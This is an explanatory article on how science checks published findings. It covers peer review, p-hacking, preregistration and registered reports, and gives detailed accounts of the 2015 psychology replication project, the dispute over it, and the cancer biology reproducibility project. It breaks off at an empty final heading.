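# Replication and registered reports as delayed checks on scientific claims

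## How a published finding is checked, and what committing in advance changes

Replication means repeating a published study with new data, often years later, to see whether its finding holds. Registration means recording a study's plan before the results exist, which commits the researchers to the plan and lets readers later compare it with the report. Researchers in medicine, psychology, economics and other fields use both to guard against published findings that look solid but turn out to be wrong.

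Peer review comes between these, and it is the check most people have in mind when they hear that a finding is "published". Researchers send a manuscript describing their study to a journal. An editor decides whether it merits a closer look and, if so, asks a few specialists, called referees, to comment on it. The editor then rejects the manuscript, asks for changes or accepts it. Once it is accepted, its claims join the scientific literature, where other researchers build on them and where doctors, companies and governments may act on them. A claim is one specific finding stated in a paper, such as that patients on a certain drug had lower blood pressure than patients on a placebo. Each claim usually rests on one statistical test, and a paper may make several claims.

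### What referees see

Referees read a report of a study but do not repeat the study, and they seldom have the means to rerun its calculations. According to *Subconscious value influences on science* (2025), they usually review neither the original data nor the research protocol, the detailed plan that the researchers followed, so they have trouble detecting fabricated or falsified data. In the interviews for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* (2025), most participants who had refereed papers did not request data or code, because the conferences did not require authors to share them. The interviews were few and covered only one area of computing, but the same reasoning would apply in any field where journals let authors decide whether to share.

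Referees also miss many of the errors in the papers they review. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 referees of the BMJ, a general medical journal, to receive training or none, and gave them papers containing nine major errors each. The referees found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. Training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, examined ten studies of such training and likewise concluded that it may improve error detection slightly.

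Two referees of the same manuscript often disagree. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two referees' ratings was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It also reports that authors in psychology journals had misstated 18% of their statistical results, errors that a careful reader could often have found with a calculator. Peer review still does some good. In one review of 22 randomised trials that the paper cites, manuscripts improved most when editors added a statistical referee. But even a good referee with unlimited time can only judge whether the study, as described in the manuscript, supports the claim, so finding out whether the same thing would happen again requires another kind of check.

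### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Researchers can test a published claim through a reproduction, a robustness check or a replication, terms they long used interchangeably. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes openness in research, adopted fixed meanings for them in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). A reproduction repeats the original analysis on the same data, for the same question, to see whether it gives the reported numbers. A robustness check keeps the question and the data but analyses them in other justifiable ways, for instance by handling patients who dropped out of a drug trial differently. A replication tests the same question with independent data.

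A reproduction can expose a coding slip or a miscopied figure, while a robustness check can expose a result that depends on one choice made by the analyst. Neither can reveal that the result was a fluke of one particular sample, because both reuse the original data. Checking for that requires collecting new data, which is usually the expensive part.

Older papers and official documents don't always use "replication" and "reproducibility" in the same way, so it is safer to look at what a team did than at what it called the work. The Center itself once ran "Reproducibility Projects" in which teams collected new data, which makes them replications. According to *Gold standard research* (2025), a commentary on an announcement by the US National Institutes of Health, the agency reserves "replicability" for doing the same experiment with the same methods and "reproducibility" for confirming a hypothesis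 by several methods.

No replication is exact. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of the original mattered, a theoretical judgement that can be wrong. A single failed replication therefore lowers confidence in the original claim but doesn't prove it false, because the new team may have tested something slightly different or chance may have hidden a real effect.

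### Significance, power and effect size

Most claims rest on a test of statistical significance. Researchers start from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and calculate a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if the null hypothesis and the statistical model's other assumptions hold. Suppose that patients on the drug end the trial with blood pressure four points lower than patients on placebo, and that p = 0.03. If the drug did nothing, about three in a hundred such trials would still show a gap of four points or more in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. This threshold, the significance level α, is also the false positive rate they accept, meaning that 5% of tests on effects that do not exist will come out significant by chance.

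People often misread p-values. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) set out the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true and does not measure the size or importance of an effect. A trivial difference can produce a tiny p-value in a big enough sample. The size of the difference or relation is called the effect size, which researchers express in natural units, such as points of blood pressure, or on a common scale, such as a correlation.

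Statistical power is the probability that a study will yield a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. It rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect. A study with 80% power misses a real effect of that size one time in five. When a study is small, chance moves its estimate a lot, and only estimates that chance has pushed upwards clear the significance threshold. If journals print mainly significant results, published effect sizes will therefore be too large on average, and an honest replication will probably find a smaller effect even where the original claim is true.

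### How false findings accumulate

Journals print mainly significant results, a tendency called publication bias. Tyner and colleagues extracted 3,066 claims, significant or not, from 200 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and found that 89.6% were significant. If every hypothesis had been true and every study had had 80% power, only 80% would have been. Some of the gap may reflect studies with higher power, but much of the rest comes from null results that authors never wrote up or left out of the papers they did write.

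Researchers can also turn a null result into a significant one by p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches significance. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, the psychologists who named the practice, recall in *False-Positive Citations* (2018) that they and many colleagues they knew had dropped measures, conditions or participants to get there. They write that everyone thought this was wrong, but only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk". A related practice is presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) named this practice, using an acronym for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Researchers dispute how much harm it does. Rubin, in *The Costs of HARKing*, argues that it is premature to blame HARKing for low replication rates, partly because referees and readers can judge a hypothesis on its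 merits regardless of when the author thought of it.

Flexible analysis can greatly increase the number of false positives in a field. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and every study has 80% power. They will detect 80 of the 100 true effects. At a 5% threshold, 45 of the 900 false hypotheses will also come out significant. If flexible analysis raises the false positive rate to 20%, the number of false positives rises to 180, while the number of true positives stays at 80.

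Someone then replicates every positive finding in a new study with 95% power. A replication succeeds if its result is significant in the same direction as the original. This confirms 76 of the 80 true findings. Only 2.5% of the false findings pass, because half of the 5% that reach significance by chance point the wrong way.

| | Fixed analysis (5% false positives) | Flexible analysis (20% false positives) |
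|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 80 |
| False positives | 45 | 180 |
| Share of positives that are true | 64% | 31% |
| Positives that replication confirms | 76 + 1.1 = 77.1 of 125 | 76 + 4.5 = 80.5 of 260 |
| Share confirmed | 62% | 31% |

So in the left-hand column, where nobody cheats, more than a third of the positive findings would fail even excellent replications. The example ignores the true effects that flexible analysis would also lift over the threshold. Including them would add about three true positives and raise the share of positive findings that are true from 31% to 32%.

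A low replication rate does not by itself show that p-hacking is to blame. A rate of 31% could come from flexible analysis, as here, or from a field that analyses its data honestly but tests hypotheses that are unlikely to be true. With a 5% false positive rate and only 27 true hypotheses in 1,000, the share of positive results that are true is again about 31%.

The general form of this calculation comes from the epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. He writes R for the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests, and 1 − β for power. The share of positive findings that are true is then

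(1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α),

which, with R = 100/900, power of 0.8 and α = 0.05, comes to the 64% in the table. A finding is more likely true than false only if (1 − β)R exceeds α. For a well-run trial that starts with even odds, he puts the share that are true at about 85%, allowing for a little bias. At the other extreme he imagines a search through 100,000 gene variants of which ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that just crosses the threshold has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being real, twelve times better than before the study and still tiny. The title of his paper is a stronger claim than the formula, however. It depends on the values that he assumed for R, for power and for bias across fields, and nobody can observe R directly.

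### How easily 5% becomes 20%

A false positive rate of 20% may sound like the work of a careless or dishonest minority. It takes very little. If an effect does not exist, one test gives the right answer with probability 1 − α, and k independent tests all give the right answer with probability (1 − α)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^k.

If no real effects exist and each test uses α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% across five independent tests and 64% across twenty. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes and reports only the one that reached significance has a 23% chance of reporting a false positive, rather than 5%.

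Repeated analyses of the same data are rarely independent, so the actual false positive rate depends on the case. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured it by simulation. They drew random numbers for two groups of 20 imaginary participants with no difference between them, ran the analyses a flexible researcher might run, and repeated this 15,000 times for each kind of flexibility. The false positive rate was 9.5% when the researcher could choose between two correlated outcome measures or their average, 7.7% when they could add ten participants per group after a nonsignificant first test, 11.7% when they could control for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three experimental conditions. When the researcher could do all four, the rate was 60.7%.

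The same paper also reports an experiment in which twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece, and then gave their birth dates. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The students were real and the statistics were legitimate, but the conclusion was impossible because a song cannot change a birth date. The researchers had exploited the kinds of flexibility that they went on to simulate.

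They did not think that most researchers who do this mean to deceive. Analysts face choices with no agreed answer, such as how slow a reaction time must be before they discard it, and people who want a certain result can easily justify the choice that produces it. In practice, the cost of paying participants often limits the number of tries, but that limit weakens when the participants are language models. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that running another version of such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, so the number of tries can grow very large without anyone noticing.

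### Fixing in advance what would count as failure

The remedy that Simmons and colleagues proposed in 2011 was mostly disclosure. Authors should report every measure and condition, and show the results with and without any exclusions. One of their six requirements went further and asked authors to decide, before collecting any data, when they would stop. Reformers have since extended this advance commitment to the whole study plan.

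A preregistration is a time-stamped public record of a study's hypotheses and analysis plan, filed before the researchers see the data. In the drug trial it might name the outcome (blood pressure after twelve weeks), the number of patients, the test and the threshold. If the test then gives p = 0.3, the prediction has failed, even if the patients' cholesterol improved. The researchers may still report the cholesterol result, but as exploration, a source of hypotheses for the next study. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, explain that a written record is needed because hindsight makes it hard, even for the person who did the work, to tell prediction from postdiction, their term for making a hypothesis from observations already in hand. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, separates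 two commitments that people often confuse. Registering a prediction makes it possible for a theory to fail, while registering an analysis plan keeps the false positive rate at its stated level, and a researcher can do either without the other. Any difference between the plan and what the researchers did or reported is a deviation. The word "preregistration" has been used for several kinds of document from several stages of a study. According to *Consistent and Precise Description of Research Outputs*, the 2025 edition of the Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, a set of standards for journals, dropped the word and instead names each document and when researchers created it.

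A registered report is a journal article that referees review as a plan and the editor accepts in principle before the results exist. The authors commit to the plan, as in a preregistration, and the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the outcome, provided the authors follow the plan. The decision to publish therefore cannot depend on the p-value. Because a null result can be published, the authors have little to gain from hunting for a significant one. The referees also see the design while its flaws are still easy to fix.

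In the example, if researchers follow their analysis plan, the field moves from the right-hand column of the table to the left. It still has 900 false hypotheses, 20 true effects that the studies miss, and 45 false positives. Preregistration alone doesn't make anyone publish null results, though it leaves a public record that the study was planned. It also reduces flexibility. Ioannidis supported registration for some research designs but thought it would pose a challenge for research meant to generate hypotheses, where nobody yet knows what to predict.

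### Five questions about any check

Arrangements for committing in advance vary considerably in strictness, and the same word can mean a binding contract or a private note. Five questions help distinguish these arrangements.

- **Who commits?** It may be the researchers alone, or also a journal, a funder or a regulator. A promise by the researchers restrains their analysis. Only a journal can promise to print a null result.
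- **To what?** A commitment can cover a hypothesis, one main outcome, a sample size or every line of the analysis code. "We will examine the effect on health" leaves room for twenty outcomes.
- **Before which event?** The event might be the recruitment of participants, the end of data collection or the first look at the data. A plan that researchers file after a first look offers little protection, because they may have written it to fit.
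- **Who checks?** Someone has to compare the report with the plan, or repeat the work. Referees, journal staff, independent teams and curious readers differ in access, skill and motive, and sometimes nobody does it.
- **What follows a failed check?** Possible consequences run from a refusal to publish, through a fine or a published correction, down to nothing at all.

With an ordinary journal article, which is a useful baseline, authors commit to nothing before they submit. Two or three referees check the text. If they find it inadequate, the authors revise it or send it to another journal, whose referees may not know what the first ones concluded.

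### What a late check can do

Replication comes after publication, and it has a smaller direct effect on the literature than one might hope. Suppose researchers in the flexible field above replicate one in twenty of its 260 positive findings. They would run 13 studies, about nine on false claims, and would show that nearly all nine were false. The other 171 false claims would remain in the literature. Researchers have little incentive to do even this much. Simmons and colleagues observed in 2011 that prestigious journals seldom published exact replications, and that a failed replication never quite refutes the original because a null result has many possible causes.

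Corrections do not always reach readers either. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon* covered 127 articles on clinical trials, 24 of which had a published erratum. Six of the 38 errors in those notices were major: they affected the analysis or interpretation of a main outcome. According to the full title, the notices can be hard to access. A doctor who has read the original article has no particular reason to look for one.

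If late checks have much value, most of it must therefore come from authors expecting to be checked. A researcher who thinks that a colleague may well repeat a study, or that a journal will rerun the code, has a reason to look harder before submitting, while one who believes that nobody will ever repeat it loses nothing by publishing a lucky result. Research practice has moved towards more care and more checking. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) describe a psychology in which sample sizes had grown enormously, hundreds of researchers preregistered their studies and leading journals routinely published replication attempts, successful or not. The Center for Open Science, in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), reports that journals across the social and behavioural sciences have tightened their rules on sharing data and code since 2018, and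 that some now check reproducibility as part of the publication process. These changes came alongside other pressures for reform, so it is hard to say how much the replications themselves contributed.

A late check cannot undo decisions already made. Simmons and colleagues list fruitless research programmes and ineffective policy changes among the harms of a false positive, and both begin as soon as somebody believes the claim. Aczel and colleagues observe that business, policy and treatment decisions often run on shorter timelines than peer review, which takes several months for one round and can take years with rejections and revisions. Replication takes even longer. A hospital might adopt a drug in the year a trial appears, only for a larger trial to show six years later that the drug does not work. The hospital can then stop prescribing it, but its patients will have taken the drug for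 six years without benefit, and some may have gone without a treatment that worked.

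## One hundred psychology studies repeated

In November 2011 a group of psychologists set out to measure how often published findings in their field would hold up when repeated. Brian Nosek, a psychologist at the University of Virginia and a co-founder of the Center for Open Science, led the work. In August 2015 its 270 authors, writing as the Open Science Collaboration, published the results in *Science* as *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. They had repeated 100 studies, 97 of which had originally reported a positive finding. Only 35 of those 97 findings were significant in the same direction the second time. Researchers had worried about false findings for years, and the project gave them an estimate of how often psychology findings replicate. According to the news site Medical Xpress (2016), the results caused "sensational headlines worldwide" about a replication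 crisis.

### How the teams chose and repeated the studies

The group took its studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals, one covering all of psychology, one social psychology, and one cognitive psychology, the study of memory, language and thought. To limit the teams' freedom to choose among articles, coordinators released them in batches, starting with the first 20 from each journal. They added more when they could no longer match the remaining articles with a suitable team. A team normally repeated the last experiment in an article, because the first is more often a preliminary demonstration, and selected one key result that rested on a single statistical test.

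The journals had published 488 articles that year. Coordinators offered 158 of them to replication teams, which claimed 111 and completed 100 replications by the deadline. Replicating many of the unclaimed articles required resources that few volunteers had, such as macaques, brain scanners or participants with autism. The sample therefore leaned towards studies that were easier to run, and the group could not tell how much this affected the result.

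Each team asked the original authors for their materials, wrote a protocol and an analysis plan, and sent both to the original authors and other project members for criticism. If the original authors preferred a different key result, the team normally used that one. The team then registered the protocol publicly, ran the study and reported the result, whatever it was. A second analyst reproduced the team's analysis from its data. The teams could neither hide a null result nor search for an analysis that gave a more favorable one, so any publication bias or p-hacking in the comparison would come from the original 2008 studies.

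The group also required each replication to have at least 80% power to detect an effect as large as the original, and the average power was 92%. If all 97 positive findings had been real and accurately measured, about 89 replications should have been significant.

### Five ways of counting success

The average effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in an outcome and a correlation of 0.2 for only 4%, so the replicated effects were typically much less useful for prediction. Researchers have no agreed definition of a successful replication, so the group used five criteria.

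| Criterion | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replication significant in the original direction | 35 of 97 | 36% |
| Original effect size inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 45 of 95 | 47% |
| Replication effect at least as large as the original | 17 of 99 | 17% |
| Original and replication data significant when combined | 51 of 75 | 68% |
| Replication team judged that the effect had replicated | 39 of 100 | 39% |

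A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for an effect, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. Even if each original study and its replication had measured the same true effect, some of the original values would have fallen outside the replication's interval by chance. For the 73 studies where the group could work this out, it expected 78.5% of the original values to fall inside the interval, and 41.1% did.

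Each criterion can mislead. By the significance criterion, a replication with p = 0.06 fails even if its effect is close to the original. By the confidence interval criterion, a near-zero effect counts as a success if the replication was too imprecise to rule out the original value. Combining the original and replication data gives the highest success rate, but it assumes that selective reporting had not inflated the original results, and the project was partly testing that assumption.

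In cognitive psychology, 21 of 42 findings (50%) were statistically significant again when repeated, compared with 14 of 55 (25%) in social psychology. The Open Science Collaboration attributed part of the gap to weaker original effects in social psychology. Cognitive psychologists also more often test the same people under every condition, which gives more statistical power with fewer participants. But effect sizes shrank by similar amounts in both subfields.

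Studies with stronger original evidence were more likely to replicate. Among original results with p below 0.001, 63% were significant again, compared with 18% of those with p above 0.04 (only 11 studies). The experience of the replicating team made little difference.

It is tempting to read the 36% as the share of findings that are true. The replications had 92% power only if the published effect sizes were correct, though, and a real effect half as large as published would leave them with about 39%. Suppose that a share t of the findings is real, and that 2.5% of the false ones pass by chance in the right direction. Then

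t × power + (1 − t) × 0.025 = 0.36.

The estimated share of true findings, t, is 37% if the replications had 92% power and 92% if they had 39% power. The same replication rate could come from either a literature where most findings are false or one where nearly all are real but half as strong as reported. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias* (2018) reports a more careful calculation of this kind. It found that between 41% and 62% of the positive findings were probably true, and that the observed rate did not fit an unbiased literature.

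### The dispute over faithful copies

In March 2016, Gilbert, King and colleagues argued in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* that the project's data were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible. They objected that the project's benchmark assumed each replication differed from the original only in using a new sample of people, when many differed in other ways too. One team used Italian participants to repeat a study of Americans' attitudes towards African Americans. Another replaced a scenario about Israeli military service with one about a honeymoon.

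To estimate how many failures such differences cause, they used data from Many Labs, an earlier project in which 36 laboratories repeated the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the "original" and found that only 65.5% of the other laboratories' results fell inside its confidence interval. At that rate, more than 34 of the 100 replications would fail even if every original claim were true. They added that the Many Labs researchers confirmed 85% of their studies by pooling data from all the laboratories, but would have confirmed only 34% by judging each study on a single replication.

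Gilbert and colleagues also argued that unfaithful copying had biased the replications towards failure. Before collecting data, the replication teams had asked the original authors whether they endorsed the protocol, and 69% did. Replications with endorsed protocols succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for those with unendorsed protocols.

Nosek and 43 co-authors replied in the same issue with *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016). They agreed that differences between laboratories lower the success rate on the confidence-interval measure. But such differences should push results up about as often as down. In roughly half of the failures that Gilbert and colleagues had counted in the Many Labs data, the second result was larger than the first. In the 2015 project, 83% of replications gave a smaller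 effect than the original, and only 5% had a confidence interval entirely above the original effect. Random error cannot easily produce such a lopsided pattern, but bias could, either in what the journals had published or in how the teams had repeated the studies.

The reply also addressed the comparison with Many Labs, whose researchers had chosen a small, ad hoc set of classic and newer findings, while the 2015 teams had tried to sample journals more representatively. Many Labs 3, which had a similar design to the first Many Labs, had a success rate of 30%. Anderson and colleagues therefore made the stronger case on sampling error and power, although they conceded that some of the failed replications had probably missed real effects.

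Whether the replications had copied the original studies faithfully was harder to settle. According to the reply, the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six differences that the critics listed, and the Italian replication had succeeded. Of the authors who had not endorsed a protocol, 18 had never responded and 11 had raised concerns. The blogger deevybee (2018) likewise objected that the critics had treated silence as evidence of an unfaithful protocol. Authors who privately doubted their finding may also have been less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat it. That would produce the same gap between endorsed and unendorsed protocols even if every team had copied the original perfectly.

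The statistical side of the dispute rested on a shaky measure, the confidence-interval criterion. Lakens (2016) thought using it had probably been a mistake, because it has no reliable benchmark and is easy to misread. Gilbert and colleagues misread it when they described the 47% as the share of replication effects that fell inside the original study's confidence interval. The project had counted how often the original effect fell inside the replication's interval.

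Anderson and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their reply that both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions were possible and that neither was yet warranted. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert, King and colleagues welcomed the concession about pessimism, but the same sentence of the reply had also ruled out their own optimism.

### Does it matter who takes part, and where?

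If differences between groups of participants explained most failed replications, the same protocol should work in some places and fail in others. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Many labs 2* by repeating 28 classic and contemporary findings with protocols that referees had reviewed in advance. They ran each protocol on about half of 125 samples, which together included 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 findings (54%) were significant in the original direction.

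Effect sizes in *Many labs 2* varied more with the finding under test than with the sample or setting. This supports Anderson and colleagues on the question of populations. A team that tests Italians instead of Americans may well get a different answer, but such differences don't seem to be the main reason why some findings replicate and others don't. The result doesn't address the complaint about poor copying, because all the laboratories that tested a given finding used the same protocol. If that protocol had left out something essential, the replication would have failed in every laboratory.

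### The contested protocols, rerun

To test whether poor copying explained the failed replications, Anderson and colleagues had proposed revising the protocols that original authors had not endorsed and running the studies again. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) did this for 10 of the 11 studies whose authors had raised concerns before the first replication. Poor copying was most likely to explain failures among these studies, and only one of the ten had replicated successfully in 2015.

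The teams prepared two protocols for each study, the 2015 version and a revision that took account of the original authors' objections. The revision then went through peer review at a journal, which invited the original authors to act as referees and turned to other experts if they could not or would not. The teams registered both versions and ran them at several laboratories with 13,955 participants. Nearly every test had more than 99% power to detect the original effect. Nosek was again one of the organisers, so he had an interest in the outcome, but the referees had settled the revised protocols before anyone collected data. He also helped to draft the summary report before he knew any of the results.

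The revisions made almost no difference. Two of the ten revised protocols gave a significant result, compared with none of the ten 2015 protocols. The median effect size was 0.04 with the 2015 protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones, against 0.37 in the original studies. On average, the revised protocols raised the correlation by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis, and neither increase differed reliably from zero. If the original effect sizes had been accurate, about nine of the ten revised protocols should have given significant results.

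Four of the six examples that Gilbert and colleagues had singled out were among the ten studies, so readers can follow them individually.

| What the critics objected to | Original | 2015 replication | 2015 protocol, rerun | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italians took part in a study of American racial attitudes | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| People who had never been to college imagined a professor calling on them | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
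| A honeymoon replaced military service in a scenario | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Young children searched a small screen, not a large one | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The teams recruited American participants for the first of these, students at elite universities for the second, and used a larger screen for the last. None of these changes brought back the original effect. The critics' strongest evidence is the honeymoon study. Its revised protocol, in which a student learns that a roommate is ending their shared lease, produced a significant effect that was larger than the old protocol's (p = 0.012 for the difference), but only a third of the original size. If the revisions had made no difference to any of the ten studies, there would still be about an 11% chance of at least one comparison with a p-value this low.

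*Many Labs 5* is strong evidence against the claim that expert advice would have made the failed replications succeed. However, it covers only ten studies and cannot rule out a difference that no expert thought to mention. Psychologists sometimes defend a finding by arguing that the original result must have depended on some unnoticed feature of its participants, place or time. This defence is often reasonable, since Israeli students in 2008 may have differed from American students ten years later in ways that mattered. But it is useful only when its proponent names the feature, so that someone can vary it and see whether the effect changes. An effect that appears only under conditions nobody can specify may be real, but other people can't rely on it, and the published claim was usually much broader.

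### What one failed replication can show

The Open Science Collaboration concluded that it had established none of the 100 effects as true and none as false. A single test can only shift the probability that an effect is real. If a finding has a 50% chance of being real, a failed replication with 92% power lowers that chance to about 8%. But if the real effect is half as large as published, the replication's power is 39%, and the same failure lowers the chance only to about 38%. Readers of a failed replication usually don't know which case applies.

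Four of the ten contested studies had the opposite outcome from the 2015 project when they were repeated again. When Ebersole and colleagues combined the data from both of their protocols, three studies that had failed in 2015 gave significant results, with correlations of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.14. The largest came from a study that used scenarios about affirmative action. It had failed in 2015 with 30 participants and a correlation of 0.18, but with 276 participants the smaller correlation of 0.14 was significant (p = 0.004). The effect was probably real but smaller than the original 0.25, and the 2015 study had been too small to detect it. The fourth, an Italian study of racial attitudes, was the only one of the ten that had succeeded in 2015, but its effect disappeared with about 550 participants for each protocol, so a single successful replication isn't conclusive either.

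The 2015 group deliberately chose breadth over depth, trying to replicate many findings once each. That design can estimate a replication rate for a set of journals, but it provides little evidence about any single claim in them. The rate also depends on which findings researchers choose to repeat, and it ranges from 30% to 78% across seven large projects that Ebersole and colleagues list. The 36% figure is now of historical interest, as a first estimate for three journals in one year. In 2026, researchers on a far larger project reported that about half of the papers they tested across the social and behavioural sciences had replicated. They compared thirteen measures of success, while the 2015 group had used five.

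## Cancer biology: what it costs to repeat an experiment

Checking a published claim costs far more in cancer biology than in psychology, where researchers can often repeat a study with a questionnaire and a few hundred volunteers. A cancer biologist may need living tumour cells, specially bred mice and many months in the laboratory. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology recorded these costs in detail. The Center for Open Science ran the project from 2013 to 2020 with Science Exchange, a company whose online marketplace connects researchers with laboratories for hire. It covered preclinical research, the work on cells and animals that comes before tests on patients.

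Two drug companies had already reported low replication rates. According to *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research*, a team at Bayer could replicate only 25% of 67 academic papers, and scientists at Amgen only 6 of 53 cancer studies. But the companies released very little about the studies that had failed or how they had repeated them, so outsiders could not tell whether the original work or the repeat was at fault. The new project would publish its plans, data and results.

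### From 193 experiments to 50

The project team chose 53 of the most cited and widely read cancer biology papers from 2010 to 2012, nearly all from the Nature, Cell and Science families of journals. It picked 193 experiments from these papers to repeat, mostly ones that supported the papers' main conclusions, and completed 50 of them, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened to the rest.

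| Stage | Experiments left | Main reasons for the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Team selects experiments | 193 | |
| Team consults the original authors | 110 | Authors did not help or share materials; some experiments proved unfeasible |
| Team submits plans for review | 97 | Costs and delays grew, and experiments further along took priority |
| Journal accepts plans | 87 | Referees rejected two plans; the team did not resubmit a third |
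| Laboratories start work | 76 | Estimates of time and cost rose |
| Laboratories finish | 50 | Cells or animals did not behave as described; costs rose further |

The first obstacle was missing data. To decide how many mice or dishes of cells a replication needs, researchers must know how large the original effect was and how much the measurements varied. The data were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments. When the team asked, authors supplied raw data for 31 more and summaries for 27, but nothing for the other 131. For 53 experiments, the original paper had shown only a representative image or graph, so the team had to estimate numbers from the height of a bar or guess at a plausible range. Social scientists often fail to share data too, but they can sometimes use public statistics.

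None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to repeat. Papers left out details such as the number of cells injected into each mouse or the days on which tumours were measured. The replication team wrote to the original authors, who were extremely helpful for 26% of the experiments and gave no help or no answer for 32%. The team never got a reply about six papers, despite repeated requests. Some authors questioned the value of replication and declined to help. One group, asked for details, replied that it had used "a standard procedure". Authors who were sent long lists of questions were only slightly less helpful than those who were sent short ones, so the amount of work requested explains little of the difference.

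For 136 experiments, the team also needed materials that no supplier sold, such as a particular line of cells or strain of mice. The original authors offered to share them for 94, but the materials did not always arrive. In one case the authors agreed to send a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used to carry a gene into cells, but the two institutions still had not finished the legal agreement more than a year later, so the team remade the plasmid from scratch.

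Laboratories often had to change even a complete protocol once they began an experiment. Of the 76 experiments they started, 51 needed changes to the plan, and the laboratories could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. One plan relied on tumour cells that glow, so that researchers could see when a mouse was ready for the drug. The mice fell ill but the glow never appeared. The laboratory selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find the right timing, and finished the experiment. Another laboratory, working on a brain cancer, needed at least 80% of its cells to take up a gene before it could go on. It tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80%. It stopped as costs rose, before it could test the original claim that killing blood vessel cells that grow from the tumour makes the tumour shrink.

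### Peer review before the work

Every replication was a registered report at *eLife*, a life sciences journal. Referees reviewed the protocol and analysis plan before laboratory work began, and *eLife* always invited at least one original author to take part. This review took 19 weeks on average. *eLife* accepted none of the 32 plans without revision and eventually published 29. After the laboratory work, referees reviewed the results, and *eLife* published 17 of the 18 finished studies. It rejected the other, which the team posted as a preprint, so the journal's promise to publish was not absolute.

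The referees could not foresee from a written plan how cells would behave in another laboratory, so their review did little to prevent problems at the bench. It was more useful later, when results disappointed people. One replication tested drugs on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, and substituted some cell lines because the team could not get all the originals. Referees did not object to the substitutes beforehand. After the drug effect failed to reach significance, they named the cell lines as a possible reason and also questioned the timing of one experiment, which was the same as in the original. They wanted the team to call the result "inconclusive". The team discussed the referees' explanations in the article but refused the label. Without the earlier review, readers could not have known that the referees objected to the cell lines only after seeing the result.

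### Nearly four years and $53,000 a paper

The whole process took an average of 197 weeks per paper:

- 30 weeks to design the replication and write the plan
- 19 weeks for peer review of the plan
- 12 weeks to prepare the experiments
- 90 weeks of laboratory work
- 24 weeks to analyse the data and write the article
- 22 weeks for peer review of the results

Reviewing the plan thus took about a tenth of the total time. Most of the delay came from the laboratory work, and the two summary papers did not appear until December 2021, nine to eleven years after the original studies.

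The cost per paper rose at every stage. The appendix to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* gives an initial budget of $25,000 per paper, an estimate of $35,750 when peer review of the plans began, $42,017 at the start of data collection, and a final average of $52,574. That average is the total of $1,524,640 divided by the 29 papers with accepted plans, though the main text gives roughly the same figure as the cost per experiment. Dividing the total by the 50 completed experiments gives about $30,500 each. Neither figure includes the project's administrative staff, whose work took longer with every delay, or the reagents and discounts that suppliers and laboratories donated.

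The project planned to cover 50 papers but tested only some of their claims, partly because costs rose. Grens, in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks*, reported a cut to 37 papers as the cost approached $40,000 per study, and Kwon, in *Effort to Reproduce Cancer Studies Scales Down to 18 Papers*, reported the later cut to 18. The team eventually finished all the planned experiments for 18 papers and some of them for another five.

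### What the 50 experiments found

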